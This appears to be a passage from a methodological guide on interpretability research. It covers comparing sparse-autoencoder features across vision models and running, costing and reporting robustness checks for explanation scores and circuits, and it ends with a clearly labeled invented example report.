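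error = Σ‖δ₂ − δ₁‖² / Σ‖δ₁‖²

A pair passes if the error is at most 0.25. If the partner changes the output in the same direction but only half as much, the error is exactly 0.25. Li tested 2,560 pairs in each of three settings, using the vision models DINOv2 and SigLIP:

| Model and layer | Features per SAE | Pairs with similar directions | Pairs that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 6,144 | 512 (20%) | 304 (12%) |
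| SigLIP, layer 11 | 6,144 | 1,338 (52%) | 1,057 (41%) |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 3,072 | 2,016 (79%) | 1,790 (70%) |

Two features count as having similar directions here if their encoder and decoder cosine similarities are both above 0.7, much like the rule for shared features on Pythia-160M. In layer 6 of DINOv2, 208 of the 512 pairs that met this standard had different effects, so counting similar directions can overstate how much two SAEs agree.

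In the control tests, none of the 3,200 pairs in each setting passed when the second SAE had random directions, and none of 4,608 passed when Li shuffled the partners among trained features. The matches that do pass are therefore very unlikely to be due to chance.

Li also checked whether a feature without a good partner had been split into several features in the other SAE. Each setting had between 544 and 2,048 pairs with dissimilar directions, and a weighted combination of all the other SAE's features reproduced the effect for at most 11 of them. Splitting therefore explains few of the failures, at least in these vision models. Nobody has shown that the percentages are similar for language models.

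Running the rest of the model for every removal is expensive, but Li found a cheaper check that uses only the layer where the SAE sits:

layer error = 1 + r² − 2rcρ

Here c is the cosine similarity of the two directions, ρ is the cosine similarity of the two features' activations across inputs, and r is the size of the second feature's activations relative to the first's. If two features have identical directions and equally large activations but ρ is only 0.5, the error is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, which is above the limit of 0.25. This check wrongly predicted the outcome for 23 to 34 of the 2,560 pairs in each setting, compared with 57 to 86 for a rule based on directions alone.

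Li also planned to test whether features that pass keep the same label in the other SAE, but the available object annotations covered too few features. If the effect of removing a feature carries over to the other SAE, both SAEs have found a feature with the same effect on the model, but an explainer could still give both copies the same wrong description.

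## Running and reporting a robustness check

A robustness check tests whether a claim still holds when researchers change settings that should not affect it. They need to decide what they are claiming, and what would count as failure, before they see the results. Otherwise, they can keep adjusting the test until the pipeline looks stable.

### The procedure

1. State the claim so that a result could contradict it. "This SAE's features are interpretable" is too vague, but "at least half of its active features have a detection score of 0.75 or more" could turn out to be false.
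2. List the choices that should not affect the claim. If the claim covers only English prose, switching to source code tests a different claim. If it doesn't mention the kind of text, the corpus belongs on the list.
3. Fix the thresholds on development data, meaning features or prompts that the final test leaves out. This includes deciding how large a change would count as failure.
4. Vary the choices on the list and keep everything else the same, including the features.
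5. Compute the statistic that matches the claim.
6. Run at least one null control, a case where the pipeline should find little or nothing.
7. Report every condition. A paper that shows only two or three alternative settings may have left out the ones that disagreed.

The type of claim determines the statistic and the control:

| Claim | Statistic | Null control |
|---|---|---|
| A rate, such as the share of features that pass | The rate in each condition | The same pipeline on a network with random weights |
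| A ranking of features | The ICC and the number of top features that two runs share | Each feature scored with another feature's description |
| A difference between two SAEs | The difference in averages in each condition | Two SAEs of the same type, trained from different seeds |
| A circuit | The Jaccard index and the circuit error | An empty circuit and a random one of the same size |
| One explanation | The share of runs that give an equivalent explanation | The same agent with the evidence removed or reversed |

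The control for rankings scores the features with the wrong descriptions, which should change their order. If the order stays much the same, the scores depend mostly on the passages.

### Working out the cost

Suppose a tester has 250 features, and each needs 11 language model calls per condition, one to write the description and ten to score it. One condition then takes 2,750 calls. The tester wants to compare four corpora, five draws, two explainers and four wordings (the original and three paraphrases). The cheapest design starts from a baseline and changes one choice at a time:

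| Condition | Number | Calls |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1 | 2,750 |
| Other corpora | 3 | 8,250 |
| Other draws | 4 | 11,000 |
| Other explainer | 1 | 2,750 |
| Other wordings | 3 | 8,250 |
| Total | 12 | 33,000 |

Running every combination takes 160 conditions (4 × 5 × 2 × 4) and 440,000 calls. For their experiments on Pythia-160M, van der Ben and colleagues made 23,665 calls in 23.7 hours, or about 1,000 an hour. At that rate, the smaller design would take 33 hours and the full one about 18 days, though sending requests in parallel would shorten both.

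The one-at-a-time design can't detect interactions, where the effect of one choice depends on another. Suppose both explainers average 0.70 on the Pile, and the baseline explainer averages 0.60 on source code. The second explainer might average only 0.40 on source code, but the design doesn't include that combination. Eleven of its 12 conditions use the baseline explainer and nine use the baseline corpus, so the results mostly describe small departures from one setup.

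If the tester suspects that two particular choices interact, it's enough to cross those two. Running both explainers on all four corpora, and varying the draws and wordings one at a time, takes 15 conditions and 41,250 calls.

A random subset of combinations is better when the tester doesn't know which combinations matter. A subset of 40 requires 110,000 calls, and each pairing of a corpus with an explainer appears in five of the 40 on average. Comparing the groups of combinations that share a pairing shows whether the gap between explainers changes from one corpus to another, because the draws and wordings vary at random within each group. But a purely random subset would miss about two of the 20 pairings of a corpus with a draw on average. The tester can avoid this by choosing at random among subsets that contain every pairing.

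A small pilot of fifty features with five draws each takes 2,750 calls, which is enough to measure an ICC near 0.5 to within about 0.13. If the pilot's ICC is close to zero, the tester should fix the scoring before running more conditions.

### Multiverse and specification-curve analysis

Psychologists use the term multiverse analysis for running every reasonable combination of choices and reporting all the results. They do this because the same raw data can produce many different datasets, depending on whom researchers exclude, how they group answers and so on. If those decisions are arbitrary, the result is partly arbitrary too.

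The method was introduced with a published claim that fertility affects how religious women are, in opposite directions for single women and women in relationships. The original analysis gave a p-value of 0.012. The reanalysis combined five definitions of high and low fertility with different ways of estimating cycle dates, classifying relationships and excluding participants. Of the 120 consistent combinations, only seven gave a p-value below 0.05. In a second, larger study, 88 of 210 combinations did.

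The analysis can also show which choice matters most. The second study made a similar claim about social attitudes, and the result depended mainly on how to classify women who were "dating or involved with only one partner". Nearly every combination was significant when these women were counted as single, and none was when they were counted as in a relationship. A clearer survey question would have removed the problem. Committing to one classification in advance would have prevented cherry-picking but hidden how much the result depended on that choice.

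In *Specification curve analysis*, Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2020) propose a similar method. Researchers identify the combinations that are justified in theory, statistically valid and not redundant, then plot all the results and test them jointly. Applied to three published findings, the method showed that one was robust, one was weak and one was not robust at all. According to *Specification Curve Analysis*, a glossary entry from the open-research group FORRT, the method differs from multiverse analysis in its plots and its use of statistical tests.

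The website Method Atlas describes the usual plot, which has two panels. The top panel shows the results from smallest to largest, and the grid below marks the choices that produced each one. In an interpretability study, each point could be the share of features that pass in one condition. If the lowest points all have a mark in the row for the source-code corpus, that corpus is responsible for the low results.

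For a joint test, the tester can run the null control under the same combinations and compare the two medians. Using one random network doubles the number of runs, and a significance test needs many more networks. Counting the combinations that support the claim can't replace this test, because the count depends on which combinations the tester includes. For example, a claim that holds on the Pile and C4 but fails on Wikipedia and source code holds on half of the corpora. Adding two more collections of web text might raise that to two-thirds while providing little new information.

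### The Stability Check

Van der Ben and colleagues propose a Stability Check for explain-and-score pipelines. The tester varies one choice, repeats the pipeline several times and calculates the ICC and the lift of the top features. Passing requires an ICC of at least 0.5 and a lift of at least 2. They recommend varying the draws by default, since this kind of repetition uses the fewest resources and often reveals the most instability. They describe passing as a minimum condition for reliable comparison and say it doesn't guarantee validity.

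Their own results across five draws show how the two thresholds work:

| Score and model | ICC | Lift, top 10 | Lift, top 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, Pythia-160M | −0.021 | 0.82 | 1.43 |
| Simulation, Apertus-8B | −0.049 | 0.97 | 0.85 |
| Detection, Pythia-160M | 0.178 | 2.09 | 1.76 |
| Detection, Apertus-8B | 0.071 | 0.99 | 1.81 |
| Fuzzing, Pythia-160M | 0.349 | 6.19 | 3.80 |
| Fuzzing, Apertus-8B | 0.162 | 4.52 | 2.68 |
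| Purity, Pythia-160M | −0.010 | 1.68 | 1.35 |
| Purity, Apertus-8B | −0.078 | 2.22 | 1.29 |

No score reaches an ICC of 0.5, but four of the eight pass on lift for the top ten. One of these is purity on Apertus-8B, which has a negative ICC and fails on lift for the top 20. Detection on Pythia-160M also passes, although the 95% confidence interval for its lift starts at zero.

A lift threshold of 2 is too low for choosing features. With 250 features and lists of ten, it corresponds to about 0.8 shared features, so two runs can pass while sharing, on average, fewer than one of their ten features. Sharing seven of the ten would require a lift of 17.5. Setting a minimum number of shared features would be clearer.

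An ICC of 0.5 is also lenient for this purpose. If scores are normally distributed, two runs will share only about a third of the features in their top tenths at an ICC of 0.5, and about half at 0.75. With 250 features and two runs, a measured ICC of 0.5 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.40 to 0.59, so a cautious tester would require the lower end of the interval to be above the threshold.

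However, the ICC threshold can be too strict for comparing the average scores of two SAEs, because averages can be steady even when the ICC is low, as they were for detection on Apertus-8B. If a claim about SAE architectures rests on averages, the tester should measure how much the difference between the SAEs' averages changes across conditions.

Van der Ben and colleagues also propose a five-field checklist for papers:

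| Field | What to report |
|---|---|
| Corpus | Name, size and kind of text |
| Sampling | Number of activating examples and how the pipeline selects them |
| Draws | Number of independent draws, acknowledging the limitation if there is only one |
| Explainer | Model name and version |
| Stability | The ICC, the lift or both |

The fields cover only the choices that were varied, so the scorer is missing, even though changing the scorer can affect the results as much as changing the explainer. Papers should also report the prompts, the activity threshold, the number of features excluded and the number of candidate descriptions. For circuits, they should report the replacement value and the aggregation method, and for agents, the number of runs, the iteration limit and the stopping rule.

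### A minimum overlap for circuits

For circuits, Méloux and colleagues suggest a mean Jaccard index above 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap datasets. They call this threshold tentative and ask for a wider discussion of it. Researchers could still publish a circuit that scores below it, with a warning about the circuit's reliability.

Two circuits of equal size have a Jaccard index above 0.8 only if they share more than eight-ninths of their edges. Two 100-edge circuits can therefore pass with 89 edges in common, but two seven-edge circuits that share six edges score 0.75 and fail. Because the threshold applies to the mean over all pairs, a set of seven-edge circuits can still pass if more than a fifth of the pairs are identical and the rest share six edges. For small circuits, a list of how often each edge appears is more informative.

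Méloux and colleagues note that an index weighted by importance might reveal a stable core of edges. One simple version divides the total score of the shared edges by the total score of all edges in either circuit. Suppose two circuits share an edge that scores 0.90, and each has one other edge that scores 0.05. Their ordinary Jaccard index is 1/3, but their weighted index is 0.90/1.00 = 0.90.

They also recommend reporting how much the circuit error varies, testing several settings and noise strengths, and disclosing when a mechanism appears only under particular settings.

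### What to do when a result is unstable

Averaging over draws can make a noisy score reliable if features have real, lasting differences. For detection on Pythia-160M, where the ICC is 0.178, the Spearman-Brown formula gives 14 draws to reach a reliability of 0.75. With 250 features at 11 calls each, that would take 38,500 calls. The confidence interval for this ICC runs from 0.126 to 0.232, so the number of draws needed could be from 10 to 21. Detection on Apertus-8B would need about 40 draws.

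Taking more draws isn't a practical fix for an ICC near zero. Simulation on Pythia-160M would need 81 draws even if its ICC were 0.036, the upper end of the confidence interval. The test itself needs to change, for example by scoring each description on more passages.

Averaging has two other limits. First, if each draw produces a new description, the average measures how well the pipeline usually describes the feature, rather than how good any one description is. A researcher who wants to publish a particular description should keep it fixed and average only over the scoring passages. Second, 14 draws of ten passages from a pool of 100 will reuse many passages, so the average may stabilize for that pool but change with a new one.

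A researcher can build a consensus circuit from the bootstrap results, for example by keeping every edge that appears in at least half of the bootstrap circuits. This removes edges that appeared by chance, but it can break a circuit that has interchangeable parts. Suppose either edge A or edge B is enough for the task, and each appears in 45% of the circuits, never together. The consensus leaves out both, so it may fail at a task that 90% of the original circuits could do.

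The consensus circuit needs its own test on new prompts. Another option is to publish the circuit that overlaps most with the others, since the pipeline actually found that one. Méloux and colleagues suggest reporting a probability distribution over circuits, with the bootstrap circuits as a first approximation.

They also suggest choosing edges partly for their stability, by penalising those whose scores vary a lot across the dataset. This should make circuits more repeatable, but it could also make them less complete by leaving out edges that matter only for some sentence templates.

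Often the best remedy is a narrower claim. These invented examples keep the part of each claim that the evidence supports:

| Original claim | What the check found | Narrower claim |
|---|---|---|
| These are the SAE's ten most interpretable features | Two draws share three of the ten | These four features were in the top 50 in all five draws |
| 60% of features are interpretable | The rate is 58–62% on web text and 35% on source code | About 60% of features pass on web text with this scorer |
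| This is the model's circuit for subject-verb agreement | Six edges recur on one template but not on others | These six edges matter for this template |
| This head copies names | Seven of ten runs agree | The head copies names on the prompts tested, but three runs gave other explanations |

A claim narrowed after the results are known still needs a test on new data. Five more draws would show whether the four features in the first row stay near the top.

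### An invented example of a report

All the names and results in this example are invented. The example uses the one-at-a-time design, with 33,000 calls for the 12 conditions and 2,750 for the null control.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Main claim | At least half of the SAE's active features have a detection score of 0.75 or more |
| Second claim | The ten highest-scoring features are the ten best described |
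| Failure rule, set in advance | The main claim fails if the pass rate is below 50% in any condition; the second fails if any other draw shares fewer than seven of the baseline's top ten |
| Features | 250 of 400 chosen at random; the other 150 had fewer than 200 activating passages in at least one corpus |
| Corpora | 10 million tokens each from the Pile (baseline), C4, Wikipedia and GitHub code |
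| Sampling | 10 random activating passages for the explainer; 50 other activating passages and 50 non-activating ones for the scorer |
| Draws | Five, shuffled separately for each feature |
| Explainers | Model A, version 3 (baseline), and Model B, version 1 |
| Scorer | Model C, version 2, at temperature zero |
| Thresholds | Pass mark and prompts fixed on 50 other features |
| Null control | An SAE trained on the same network with random weights |

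| Condition | Features that pass | Top ten shared with baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 52% | – |
| Draw 2 | 50% | 3 |
| Draw 3 | 54% | 2 |
| Draw 4 | 49% | 4 |
| Draw 5 | 53% | 3 |
| C4 | 49% | 2 |
| Wikipedia | 47% | 2 |
| GitHub code | 31% | 1 |
| Model B as explainer | 55% | 4 |
| Paraphrase 1 | 52% | 8 |
| Paraphrase 2 | 51% | 9 |
| Paraphrase 3 | 53% | 8 |
| Null control | 22% | – |

Stability across the five draws, measured by ICC(2,1), is 0.46 (95% confidence interval 0.40 to 0.52). The predicted ICC for the average of all five draws is 0.81.

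Both claims fail. On the Pile, C4 and Wikipedia, 47% to 55% of features pass, compared with 31% on source code, each with a sampling error of about 6 percentage points. Since 22% also pass in a random network, we cannot conclude from a passing score alone that the model learned the feature. We rank the features by their average over the five draws but do not claim to know which ten are best.

The check did not cover other scorers, other layers, SAEs trained from other seeds, combinations of changes, or features too rare to have 200 activating passages in every corpus.
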